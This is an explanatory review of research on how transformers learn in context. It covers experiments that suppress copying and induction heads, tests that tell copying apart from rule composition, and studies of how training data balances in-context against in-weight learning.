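Excluding the target matters because some tasks have few possible answers. In one task, the model names the instrument a musician plays, and there are only four answers. If all four were equally common, the right one would appear among five random examples $1 - (3/4)^5$, or 76%, of the time. The ordinary model scored 23.9% on standard prompts and 0.0% on target-excluded ones, so its apparent knowledge of musicians was probably repetition. Answers rarely repeat in the capitals task, and excluding the target made almost no difference there. The ordinary model scored 29.6% on standard prompts and 30.7% on target-excluded ones, and the HAPAX model scored 42.3% on both.

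The HAPAX model did much worse on the three tasks with whole sentences or passages, at least on standard prompts:

| Task | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, target-excluded | HAPAX, target-excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 20.4 | 5.2 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |

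If a sentiment task has two equally common labels, five random examples will include both labels about 94% of the time. A model that has learned not to repeat text will then tend to output neither, which could explain why HAPAX scored 17.4%. But the ordinary model's 64.6% isn't much better than choosing between the two labels at random. Without the three sentence-level tasks, the averages on standard prompts would be 18.8% for the ordinary model and 20.4% for HAPAX.

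Target-excluded prompts are not a neutral test either. They more than doubled the HAPAX model's accuracy on sentiment, although the texts were no easier to classify. All the examples show the wrong label, so a tendency not to repeat text pushes the model towards the right one. In another HAPAX model, with 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on sentiment rose from 28.8% to 86.7%. A model could get such a score without understanding the query, by recognising that the examples show sentiment labels and giving the one that hasn't appeared.

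Standard prompts thus favour a model that repeats labels, while target-excluded prompts favour one that avoids them. The fairest comparison is on tasks where the exclusion makes almost no difference, which are translation and tasks about word forms and meanings. HAPAX did better on both. For example, it gave the right past tense 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model. HAPAX might still have an advantage on these tasks if the ordinary model sometimes repeats an answer from the examples by mistake. The results are therefore better evidence that abstractive ability survived than that it improved.

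The timing also suggests that abstractive learning can develop without strong copying coming first. On target-excluded prompts, the two models began to improve at about the same point in training. In two additional pairs of training runs, accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose in both models together. If strong copying had to develop first, the HAPAX model should have improved later or not at all.

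The HAPAX model also developed function-vector heads, which mattered more for abstractive tasks than the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Its concept-head scores were similar to the ordinary model's. Some function-vector heads begin as induction heads in ordinary training, but a model with very few strong induction heads can evidently develop function-vector heads too.

Removing two previous-token heads from the ordinary model reduced its few-shot accuracy almost to zero. Removing such heads did less damage to the HAPAX model, and less still to the stricter variant. Ordinary training therefore seems to make a model rely on part of the copying circuit for abilities that another model can learn while relying on it much less. Ablating only the ordinary model would have suggested that those heads are essential for few-shot learning.

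### What the token-loss difference measures

HAPAX affected the token-loss difference very differently. In the two additional ordinary runs, this measure peaked at 0.45 nats around step 1,600 and then settled at 0.42. In the HAPAX runs, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, so the models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th, probably because later tokens are more likely to complete a repeated pair and HAPAX models are bad at predicting such tokens.

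The researchers then calculated the difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden rise disappeared, and both models improved gradually, with no statistically significant difference between them. The 2025 version reported a slight advantage for HAPAX on this measure, but the revised version does not.

Most of the early jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore probably reflects the model learning to copy. This is compatible with their evidence that induction heads drive the jump. But the jump is weak evidence of whether a model can learn abstractive tasks, since the HAPAX models learned them while their token-loss difference was falling below zero.

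### Limits of the HAPAX evidence

The HAPAX model could still copy to some extent and had one strong prefix-matching head, so a weak copying mechanism might be enough to get richer learning started. Thresholded-HAPAX is a better test because it could hardly copy random tokens. It still named capitals with 29.1% accuracy, about the same as the ordinary model, and did better at translation. But its average over the 34 tasks was 10.9% on standard prompts and 12.8% on target-excluded ones, lower than the ordinary model's on both. Some abstractive learning may benefit from copying, or losing more than half of the training signal may simply have lowered the model's scores. The control with random omissions can't distinguish these explanations because it left out only 31.7% of positions.

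Most of the scores are also low. For synonyms, the ordinary model scored 1.2% and HAPAX 2.4%. The difference is statistically significant, but neither model could do the task well. The evidence is stronger for tasks such as plurals, where the scores were 63.9% and 76.6%. Both models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, which suggests they learned something from the examples. Still, these results can't show whether copying is necessary for complex abilities that a model of this size doesn't have.

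The main accuracy figures come from one training run of each kind, so their confidence intervals reflect the number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. Two additional runs of each kind used different random seeds, hardware and numerical precision. Eight and nine heads passed 0.8 in the ordinary ones, compared with one and two in the HAPAX ones.

The overall result also held in the 2.8-billion-parameter models, where the ordinary model averaged 23.0% on standard prompts and HAPAX averaged 25.2%. But the results for some tasks reversed with model size, so the general pattern is more reliable than the result for any one task. For example, the smaller HAPAX model scored 59.0% at writing words in capitals, against 78.2% for the ordinary model, while the larger HAPAX model scored 81.3% against 72.8%.

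HAPAX was also much worse at predicting ordinary text. At step 5,000, its loss was 1.09 nats higher than the ordinary model's, which means it assigned the correct next token about a third as much probability, in geometric mean. However, its loss was lower than the ordinary model's at the tested positions that copying couldn't predict. If the whole gap came from the 31.7% of positions that HAPAX omits, its loss there would be about 3.4 nats higher on average.

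Positions that copying can't predict make up 68.3% of the loss in ordinary training and all of it under HAPAX. This extra emphasis may improve abstractive learning directly, which could hide some harm from discouraging copying. The averages would then be similar because the two effects cancel out. The control doesn't rule this out because it omitted both kinds of position at random.

In 2025 the researchers concluded that inductive copying "is not essential" for learning abstractive in-context learning mechanisms. They now conclude that the link in training between induction circuits and abstractive in-context learning "is weaker than previously hypothesized". The later wording fits the evidence better. The experiment shows that a model can learn several simple abstractive tasks with much less copying and without the usual sudden growth of induction heads. It doesn't show that a model could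 learn them with no copying at all.

### Training data that speeds up or delays induction heads

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. When they changed the training data to speed up or delay the formation of induction heads, a measure of in-context learning changed too.

They first estimated how much each piece of training text contributed to a particular induction head. Let $f$ measure how strongly the head promotes the right token in repeated random sequences, and let $L(z)$ be the loss on a piece of text $z$. The estimated influence of $z$ is

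$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla f$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ is the direction in which changing the head's weights would strengthen copying the most, and $-\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in which training on $z$ moves them. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse corrects for that curvature. A positive score means training on $z$ should strengthen the head's copying.

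The researchers applied this to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest model, they scored about a million pieces of text from the period when the head formed and selected the top 100,000. They then retrained the model, either excluding these texts from training or adding extra copies. Excluding them delayed or weakened the head, and adding copies made it form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen texts had little effect.

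The most influential texts were highly repetitive. They included XML, computer code, mathematical typesetting, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Repetition alone doesn't explain their effect, because control texts with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens helped less. Chen and colleagues used another language model to identify patterns in the influential texts and write programs that generated similar text. Adding this artificial text raised induction scores by about 10–16% in all four models. Text based on the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than text based on the larger model did.

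Induction heads did not depend on any small set of texts. They still developed when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the training texts during the period when the heads normally form. Models trained with and without the most influential texts also ended up with similar induction scores.

Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50. The earlier induction heads formed, the sooner this measure improved. The researchers describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, although they acknowledge that other factors might be involved. For example, they changed the data rather than the heads themselves, and highly repetitive text could also teach the model other ways to use repetition.

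The results don't contradict HAPAX, because they were measured with a version of the token-loss difference, and in both studies less copying went with a smaller benefit from context on this measure. The results would conflict only if delaying induction heads also delayed abstractive few-shot learning. Checking this would require testing the same models on target-excluded prompts throughout training, but the smallest Pythia models might be unable to do such tasks at all.

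Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, a preprint, controlled induction heads more directly by changing how much individual tokens counted in training. They used a model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no multilayer perceptrons. For each token, they estimated how giving it slightly more weight would affect how freely each head's weights could vary without increasing the loss. If $dh$ is a small change in the weights of the tokens and $d\mu$ is the resulting change in the heads, then

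$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

where $\chi$ is the matrix of these estimates. Inverting the equation, as far as possible, gives the change in the data that should produce a chosen change in the heads. For the induction circuit, the calculation mostly picked out tokens that completed a repeated pair, much like the tokens that HAPAX omits.

They trained four models at each of four settings, multiplying the weight of these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

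Induction heads recovered when Chen and colleagues removed influential texts, but not when Wang and Murfet set the weight of the selected tokens to zero. This is probably because Chen and colleagues removed at most about a tenth of the texts, and only for a limited period, so the model still had plenty of repetition to learn from. Wang and Murfet removed most of the reward for copying throughout training, as HAPAX does. Their results support the HAPAX finding that induction heads depend on this reward, but they did not measure few-shot accuracy, so they did not test the HAPAX finding about it.

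## Does a model copy the nearest example or apply the stated rule?

A model that repeats the most similar example and a model that applies the rule behind the examples often give the same answer. Suppose a prompt defines endings in an invented language, with "-or" for small things and "-um" for single ones, and contains the line "small one rell = rell-or-um". If the query is "small one wug", a model can reach "wug-or-um" either by copying both endings from that line or by combining the two definitions. In such cases, few-shot accuracy can't show which strategy the model used.

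Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, a preprint, chose queries for which the two strategies give different answers. A shortened prompt in their format would be:

- *small blick = blick-or*
- *big dax = dax-il*
- *one fep = fep-um*
- *many tove = tove-nak*
- *small one rell = rell-or-um*
- *big one mip = mip-il-um*
- *big many zorn = zorn-il-nak*
- *small many wug =*

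The definitions give "wug-or-nak", a combination of endings that no example shows. The closest example is "small one rell", and copying its endings gives "wug-or-um". "Closest" here means most similar, since the researchers shuffled the lines. They also drew new words and endings for every prompt, so a model couldn't have memorised the answer.

"Big many zorn" also shares a property with the query, but inductive copying favours "-um". When the model has written "wug-or", the earlier part of the prompt contains "-or" followed by "-um" but never by "-nak".

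Both endings of the correct answer are also in the prompt. A model could look up "small" to find "-or", look up "many" to find "-nak", and copy each one. The test therefore distinguishes reusing a whole pattern from selecting and recombining its parts. It can't show whether the model is copying at all, whereas a capitals prompt that leaves out the target can. The prompt also doesn't state the rule in words, so the model has to infer each ending's meaning from the examples.

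### Models that copy and models that compose

The researchers compare the probabilities of the two answers:

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_{\text{copied}}}{p_{\text{copied}} + p_{\text{correct}}}$$

If a model gives "wug-or-um" a probability of 0.03 and "wug-or-nak" a probability of 0.01, P(copy) is 0.75. P(copy) ignores all other answers, so the researchers added two more tests. In the first, they added "wug-il-um" and "wug-il-nak" as candidates and checked whether the correct form was the most probable of the four. In the second, the model had to write the form without seeing any candidates.

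Six of the 17 models mostly copied, with P(copy) between 0.73 and 0.91. Eight mostly composed the right form, with P(copy) of 0.21 or less, and three were close to 0.5. The table shows some of the 17 models.

| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranks first of four (%) | Writes correct form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7 | 3 |
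| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69 | 30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86 | 43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100 | 93 |

Size doesn't explain the grouping. All five Pythia models were in the copying group, including Pythia 12B, while Qwen3 1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters as Pythia 12B, composed. Larger models copied less within each of the two Qwen families, but Pythia showed no steady trend.

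Choosing the correct form was easier than writing it. OLMo-2 7B ranked the correct form first on 69% of prompts but wrote it on only 30%. On 63% of prompts, the model stopped after one ending. That might be another form of copying, since several example lines also have only one ending.

To find out which part of the prompt determined the answer, the researchers blocked attention either to the ending "-um" in the closest example or to the requested value, the word "many" in the query. They measured $m = \ln p_{\text{correct}} - \ln p_{\text{copied}}$ with and without blocking. Blocking the closest ending raised $m$ from −2.1 to +2.6 nats in Pythia 2.8B, making the correct answer more likely than the copied one. Blocking the requested value lowered $m$ from +8.9 to −1.5 nats in Qwen3 8B, making the copied answer more likely.

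The difference between the sizes of the two effects shows which source has more control:

$$D = |\Delta m_{\text{closest ending}}| - |\Delta m_{\text{requested value}}|$$

Among the models tested, $D$ was positive in every Pythia model and negative in every composing model. Low-precision arithmetic had exaggerated the effects in Pythia, but $D$ remained positive when the researchers recalculated it more precisely.

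The copying models do use the query. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues patched a different requested value into the model, as if the query had asked for "many" instead of "one". Pythia models then wrote the right form 59–69% of the time if the examples already showed the newly requested combination, but at most 8% of the time if they didn't. So Pythia can use the query to choose between combinations shown in the examples, but it can rarely produce a new one.

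### The order of events in training

Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, from the research institute Ai2. They estimated when the model first reached a fixed threshold on each measure.

| Event | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word in 85% of answers | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the first property alone in 70% | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the examples show in 50% | 224 billion |
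| Requested value gains more control than the closest example | 336–630 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second property alone in 70% | 338 billion |
| Ranks the new combination first of four above the chance rate of 25% | about 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the new combination in 15% | about 3.6 trillion |

The model thus came to depend more on the query than on the closest example long before its accuracy rose above chance. On a new set of prompts, this shift occurred in the same interval, and accuracy passed chance at 1.79 trillion tokens.

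The delay is partly due to how the researchers measured accuracy. The checkpoint at 630 billion tokens was the first with a negative $D$ and the first with P(copy) below 0.5. The correct form was already competitive with the copy, but it counted as accurate only if it also beat the other two candidates. The last two dates also depend on the thresholds, and 15% is a low threshold for saying that the model can write the form.

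The researchers then followed 16 other training runs. Six also ended with above-chance accuracy, and in each, the first checkpoint with a negative $D$ came no later than the first with above-chance accuracy. Only two, OLMo-3 7B and Comma, passed every check of the proposed order, as OLMo-2 7B had. Marin 8B already had a negative $D$ and above-chance accuracy at its first public checkpoint, so which came first is unknown. In an older OLMo model, $D$ stayed near zero until after accuracy had risen.

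The remaining ten runs never rose above chance accuracy, and $D$ did not become negative and stay negative in any of them. More text alone doesn't seem to be enough. Pythia trained on only 300 billion tokens, which might explain its failure, but OLMoE was still below chance after 5 trillion, whereas Comma had passed the threshold by 818 billion.

The order also depends on how the prompt presents the task. When pairs of symbols replaced word endings, OLMo-2 7B passed the writing threshold at about 130 billion tokens and the accuracy threshold at about 140 billion. The change in control came at about the same time, so it didn't clearly come first in this version. The model didn't reach the threshold for writing combinations already shown in the examples until 815 billion tokens.

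The preprint *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence that copying comes early. It tested 91 simple and composite tasks on checkpoints of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying first, and mostly learned composite tasks after their parts. For example, a model would usually learn to turn "run" into "running" and to write words in capitals before it could turn "run" into "RUNNING". The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, when the researchers used a fixed accuracy threshold for every task, but not when they dated each task by when a model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

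This is the usual order in ordinary training, but models may not need to follow it. Şahin and colleagues found that abstractive abilities could develop with much less copying. Fine-tuning produced a different order too. When Yang and colleagues trained Pythia 1.4B directly on the made-up-word task, accuracy rose above chance within 10 or 20 steps and $D$ became negative at step 20. The model kept its tendency to copy as it learned to compose. The closest example still had an effect of several nats, while the effect of the requested value grew from 2 nats to more than 20.

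### Suppressing copying and practising composition

Yang and colleagues tested whether suppressing the copying heads would let SmolLM2-360M produce the correct answer. They continued the model's training with a penalty on ten heads that favoured the copied answer, which reduced these heads' attention to the closest ending from about a third to less than 1%. P(copy) still ended at about 0.56, and the model never wrote the correct form. This suggests that the heads were not merely overriding a correct answer that the model could already produce.

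Interfering with induction heads in a trained model gave a similar result. The researchers took the 16 heads with the highest induction scores in Pythia 2.8B and replaced their outputs at the answer position with outputs from other prompts. When given "wug-or", the model chose the correct next ending 49% of the time, up from 18%. But when it had to write the whole form itself, its accuracy rose only from 5% to 11%. Its accuracy on combinations shown in the examples fell from 81% to 56%. Induction heads therefore bias the model towards the wrong ending, but removing that bias doesn't enable it to build the right form reliably.

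Training on worked examples taught SmolLM2-1.7B to apply the stated rule instead of copying. The researchers continued training the model on a billion tokens, with 3% of the text replaced by synthetic documents. Each document contained definitions of some endings, questions about various combinations of them, and the answers. After 50 million tokens, only about 1.5 million of them from these documents, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to almost zero. At the end of training, the model wrote the correct form 99.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% after the same amount of ordinary text. Its performance on general text hardly changed. Replacing the same share of text with real passages that define a term and then use it did not have this effect.

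Most of SmolLM2-360M's improvement at writing new combinations came from practice at answering queries with the document's own definitions, rather than from practice at new combinations. To test this, the researchers trained the model on another set of documents, in which every requested combination already appeared with a different word. In two training runs, the model then wrote new combinations 65% and 77% of the time, compared with 71% and 84% when the training documents asked for new combinations.

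The synthetic documents used the same kind of definitions and queries as the test, with different words and endings, so a model could have learned to handle this format and little else. The smaller model improved on versions of the test with code symbols and with Southern Quechua noun endings, but those versions keep the same underlying structure.

Results from five larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, better indicate how far the skill transfers. The researchers trained small sets of added weights on similar documents, after which these models wrote the correct form 91–100% of the time. None improved in general on other tests of composition, including SCAN, in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. OLMo-2 7B did worse on SCAN by 17–22 percentage points. Conversely, exercises in following definitions made the 1.7-billion-parameter model better at classification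 with made-up labels, but didn't help it with word endings.

### Copying random tokens

In earlier experiments, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025, *Illusion or Algorithm?*) tested how reliably models follow patterns when the prompt contains no conflicting example. They asked whether in-context learning relies on memorised training text or works like a symbolic algorithm, which would apply the same rule to any tokens. They tested Pythia models of ten sizes, at checkpoints throughout training, and several Llama models. Four of the six tasks used random tokens.

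In the simplest task, the model saw a random sequence, some unrelated tokens and then the start of the sequence again. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters continued it correctly at least 93% of the time, which memorised text can't explain because the sequence was random.

The models did worse with rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token was from its position in the model's vocabulary, since common sequences are added first when the vocabulary is built. In the larger Pythia models, accuracy correlated with this position at about −0.7. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens was largest when copying first appeared, at about step 1,000, and stopped shrinking after about 20,000 steps.

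They consider this a refutation of the claim by Olsson and colleagues that models can continue such patterns "regardless of what A and B are". Taken literally, that claim is refuted. But a model could have a general copying circuit that works less accurately on rare tokens because training has given it poorer vectors for them. The frequency effect alone doesn't show whether the model has such a circuit or a mechanism that isn't algorithmic at all. Vocabulary position is also an imperfect measure, as ordinary whole words did better than tokens from every part of the vocabulary, even the most common.

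Another task shows more directly that these models don't copy by the simple inductive rule. Niu and colleagues put ten random tokens between the repeated pattern and its ending, and used different random tokens the second time. The token just before the answer stayed the same, so finding its earlier occurrence and copying the next token would still have given the right answer. Yet Pythia 12B's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. The drop makes sense if the model's heads match several preceding tokens, as some induction heads seem to do.

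In the task closest to the made-up-word test, the model had to give the token at a fixed position in a list of four, such as the second. Examples with other lists showed which position to choose. Pythia 12B got the first item right 78% of the time and the last 90%, but the second only 22% and the third 30%. Random choice among the four would give 25%. Llama 3.1 8B did better on all four positions, but reached only 40% on the second and 34% on the third. So a model can copy long random sequences almost perfectly and still often fail to pick the right token using a simple rule.

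The other two tasks also required knowledge from the weights. In one, the model translated common words, and in the other it had to work out that if Canada and Germany exchanged capitals, Germany's would be Ottawa. Copying random sequences improved suddenly between steps 512 and 1,000, but translation improved gradually over much of training. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a strict symbolic algorithm. Both studies suggest that copying a pattern and selecting the right parts of it are different abilities. A wrong answer in the random-token tasks could have many causes, whereas the made-up-word test compares the correct answer with one particular mistake.

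### Rules stated in words

Models can also fail to follow a rule that the prompt states explicitly. The preprint *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) uses prewritten conversations in which the user gives an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, but the earlier replies attributed to the model follow a different pattern. After enough of these replies, models could switch from following the instruction to continuing the pattern. Their scores on standard capability tests didn't predict well which models would switch.

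A one-sentence instruction can be enough to change which word a model predicts. In the preprint *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another. For example, if "mouse" means "letter", the model should complete "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the" with "mouse". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the normal word from 18% to 2%.

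The researchers then added one sentence between the instruction and the query. An ordinary sentence about a letter made the model prefer "letter" again, and so did a sentence that used the words the other way round, such as "The letter eats crumbs". Without the instruction, these sentences had little effect.

In both cases, the added sentence contained the word that the model then preferred. Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because an ordinary sentence about a mouse made "mouse" less likely as the word for a letter. The model's preference seems to have depended on how the sentence used the word, but the study measured only output probabilities, so it can't identify the mechanism.

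## How do experiments separate in-context from in-weight learning?

Suppose a small model trains on handwritten characters, where character X always has the label 24 and character Y always has the label 25. A prompt then shows several drawings of X with the label 24, and the model labels a new drawing of X correctly. It may have matched the new drawing to the earlier ones and copied their label, or it may have used a link between X and 24 that training stored in its weights. A correct answer can't show which happened, so researchers change the prompt to make either the examples or the stored link useless.

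### Relabelling a character or leaving it out

To test in-context learning, the experimenter labels X as 0 and Y as 1 throughout the prompt and then asks for the label of another X. The weights associate X with 24, so the model has to use the prompt to answer 0. To test in-weight learning, the experimenter shows only other characters with their usual labels and then asks for the label of X. The prompt doesn't contain 24, so the model has to recall it from its weights.

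A third strategy is to copy any label from the prompt, whether or not its character matches the query. The table shows what each strategy would produce when the query is X.

| Strategy | Usual labels, X in the prompt | X and Y relabelled 0 and 1 | X left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the trained label | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Copy the label of the matching character | 24 | 0 | Nothing to match |
| Copy any label in the prompt | 24 or another label | 0 or 1 | A wrong label |
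| *Correct answer* | *24* | *0* | *24* |

In the 2022 study that established this design, Chan and colleagues graded the relabelling test by comparing only the model's scores for 0 and 1. Chance is therefore 50%, and a model that copied indiscriminately would also get 50%. However, a model can pass even if it scores 24 higher than both 0 and 1. The test therefore shows that a model can use the prompt, but not that it would do so if it could give any answer.

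Their main version of the test used new characters, but relabelled characters from training gave similar results, with slightly higher accuracy.

The test for in-weight learning can underestimate what a model has stored. The test prompt leaves the queried character out of its examples, which makes it unlike the training data if every training sequence included that character among its examples. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a model on such sequences. It labelled them perfectly, but its accuracy on the in-weight test rose very slowly. A model could also solve every training sequence and fail both the in-context and in-weight tests if it used its stored label only to pick out the same label in the prompt, as in the hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues described in 2025.

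Earlier few-shot research had usually reshuffled the labels during training as well, which forces a model to use its context. Chan and colleagues kept the labels fixed, so that either strategy would work in training and the tests could show which one had developed. Kapl and colleagues trained models both ways, with fixed labels to let the strategies compete and with reshuffled labels to leave only the in-context strategy. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* uses a token-pair version, which tests in-context learning only on rare tokens and in-weight learning on common tokens whose pair is missing from the prompt.

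### How training data shifts the balance

Chan and colleagues took their characters from Omniglot, a public collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing for the model to label. The model was a transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 parameters.

In "bursty" sequences, the queried character appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character also appeared three times, so that the model couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. In the other sequences, all the characters were drawn at random from 1,600, so the queried one would appear among the eight examples only about 0.5% of the time, and looking for a match would almost never help.

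As the share of bursty training sequences increased, the model did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weight test. Aoyama and colleagues point out that burstiness in this sense combines the frequency and reliability of repetition, which they later varied separately. The 2022 results therefore can't show which matters more.

Rarer characters also favoured in-context learning. With 90% of sequences bursty, Chan and colleagues increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, so each appeared a sixteenth as often. In-context learning improved and in-weight learning declined. Even after the same number of encounters per character, the model with 1,600 characters had stored much less, so fewer encounters don't fully explain the decline.

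The trend continued when the researchers rotated and reflected the drawings to make 12,800 classes. However, some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection, so the model would have seen the same shape with several labels. That alone can favour in-context learning. In-context learning increased when the researchers deliberately gave each character several possible labels but used only one of them within any sequence. Words with several meanings are somewhat similar, since a word like "bank" tends to keep one meaning within a document.

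More varied drawings had the same effect, which surprised the researchers. They compared classes that contained a single image, the same image with random noise, and all 20 drawings. Greater variety makes a character harder to recognise from either the context or the weights, but it hampered in-weight learning more. Singh and colleagues later compared variety within classes with the rarity of each class, holding the total number of different images at 256,000. A model trained on 12,800 classes of 20 images reached a higher peak of in-context learning than one trained on 1,600 classes of 160. Beyond some point, more variety within a class lowered the peak.

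The training data did not produce in-context learning without a suitable architecture. Chan and colleagues also trained 60 recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary instead of looking back at earlier positions. The networks had different training settings and either two or 12 layers, but none did better than chance on the in-context test. They were nearly as good as transformers at in-weight learning, so a stronger preference for memorising doesn't explain their failure.

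### Why skewed data lets both kinds of learning coexist

In the experiments so far, every character was equally common, and no model did well on both tests. Language is different, because a few words are very common and most are rare. A Zipfian distribution describes this pattern. If $x$ is the rank of a class, with 1 the most common, the probability of drawing it is

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

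The exponent $\alpha$ sets the skew. For 12,800 classes, the formula gives these shares of all draws:

| Exponent | Most common class | Ten most common | All 12,790 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | 71% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

With an exponent of 0, the model of Chan and colleagues learned from context but stored almost nothing in its weights. With a very steep skew, it stored the common classes but no longer learned from context. With an exponent of 1, it did well on both tests. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but the researchers describe the match as a coincidence and expect the best value to depend on the training set-up. Singh and colleagues also found both kinds of learning at an exponent of 1, if training stopped early enough, but found no in-context learning at an exponent of 2.

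The model with an exponent of 1 used in-weight learning for the ten most common classes and in-context learning for the rest. In the in-weight test, no model did better than chance on those other classes, whatever its exponent.

In the in-context test, the model did very well when it had to choose between 0 and 1, the two labels in the prompt. When Chan and colleagues counted all the labels as possible answers, its accuracy was lower because it often gave a label that wasn't in the prompt. The model could evidently use both in-context and in-weight learning, but it didn't reliably choose the right one for the test.

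The simplified model of Bryan Chan and colleagues (2024) gives one reason for the division. Its in-weight predictor learns each input separately. If there are $C$ possible labels and training has shown input $x$ to the model $N_x$ times, the expected loss above the lowest possible value is at most about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}$$

With ten labels, this is roughly 1.0 nats after 10 encounters, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the prompt and gives more weight to those of similar items. More encounters with $x$ don't help it directly, and irrelevant labels in the prompt make its answer less certain. If $k$ of the $L$ examples have the wrong label, and the weight on a similar item can be at most $e^2$ times that on a dissimilar one, its loss is at least about

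$$\frac{k}{k+(L-k)e^{2}}$$

When three of eight examples have the right label, the minimum is 0.18 nats. A model that picks the better predictor for each input will therefore use its weights for an input it has seen 1,000 times, but the prompt will often be the better source for an input it has seen ten times. Skewed data contain many inputs of both kinds.

The calculation depends on limiting how sharply the in-context predictor can favour similar items. Without that limit, the predictor could ignore the irrelevant labels completely, and the weights would have no clear advantage whenever the prompt contained a match.

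### Sudden in-context learning in a two-layer network

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the main effects in a much simpler setting. Each item was a point in 63 dimensions, drawn at random near the centre of its class, and each class had one of 32 labels. A sequence contained eight items with their labels, followed by an item to classify. The network had two attention layers with one head each, and a small multilayer perceptron that then chose the label.

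Besides testing new classes, Reddy swapped the labels of familiar classes in the prompt and checked whether the network gave the swapped label. More classes, more bursts and more variety within a class again favoured in-context learning, and an exponent of 1 again produced both kinds of learning.

Reddy explains the coexistence of in-context and in-weight learning as a race between two ways of reducing the loss. The network memorises common classes quickly, while the many rare ones keep the loss high enough for it to learn the in-context solution. It then gets nearly every training sequence right, which leaves little loss to drive further memorising. Reddy's account depends on how fast each strategy develops, whereas Bryan Chan and colleagues compare how accurate the two predictors are.

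In some runs, Reddy mixed sequences that could be solved only from the prompt with sequences that often required information stored in the weights. The network learned both strategies, even though all the classes were equally common, so the trade-off isn't caused by a lack of room for both. When either source is enough, learning to use one reduces the pressure to learn to use the other.

In-context accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped to 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to pick at random from the eight labels in the prompt, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The jump came when the two layers formed an induction circuit.

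To explain why the jump is so abrupt, Reddy reduced the process to three numbers, all of which start at zero. Call them $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first is how strongly a label attends to the item just before it, the second is how strongly the query attends to a label that follows a matching item, and the third is how well the final classifier tells the labels apart. For $N$ examples and $L$ possible labels, the loss is

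$$\ln\!\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

where

$$z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,c,\qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,c,\qquad y=b\,\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+N}$$

Here $z$ is the lead of the correct label over the other labels in the prompt, and $z'$ is its lead over labels that aren't in the prompt. While $c$ is zero, both leads are zero whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, so at first only changing $c$ can reduce the loss, and improving the attention layers has no effect. During this slow phase, $c$ grows and the network learns to prefer labels in the prompt to those outside it.

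After that, $a$ and $b$ reinforce each other. The query gives the correct label a share $e^{y}/(e^{y}+2N)$ of its attention. With eight examples and $b = 6$, that share is 11% at $a = 0$, 22% at $a = 1$ and 82% at $a = 3$. A moderate change in the first layer has a large effect on the output because each step feeds into the exponential of the next.

The formula also predicts that in-context learning is harder to learn when every prompt contains all the possible labels. Choosing a random label from the prompt is then no better than choosing any label, so the slow phase brings no improvement. Reddy tested this with eight labels, each appearing once in every prompt. Two of six training runs found the in-context solution, and the other four settled on a worse one.

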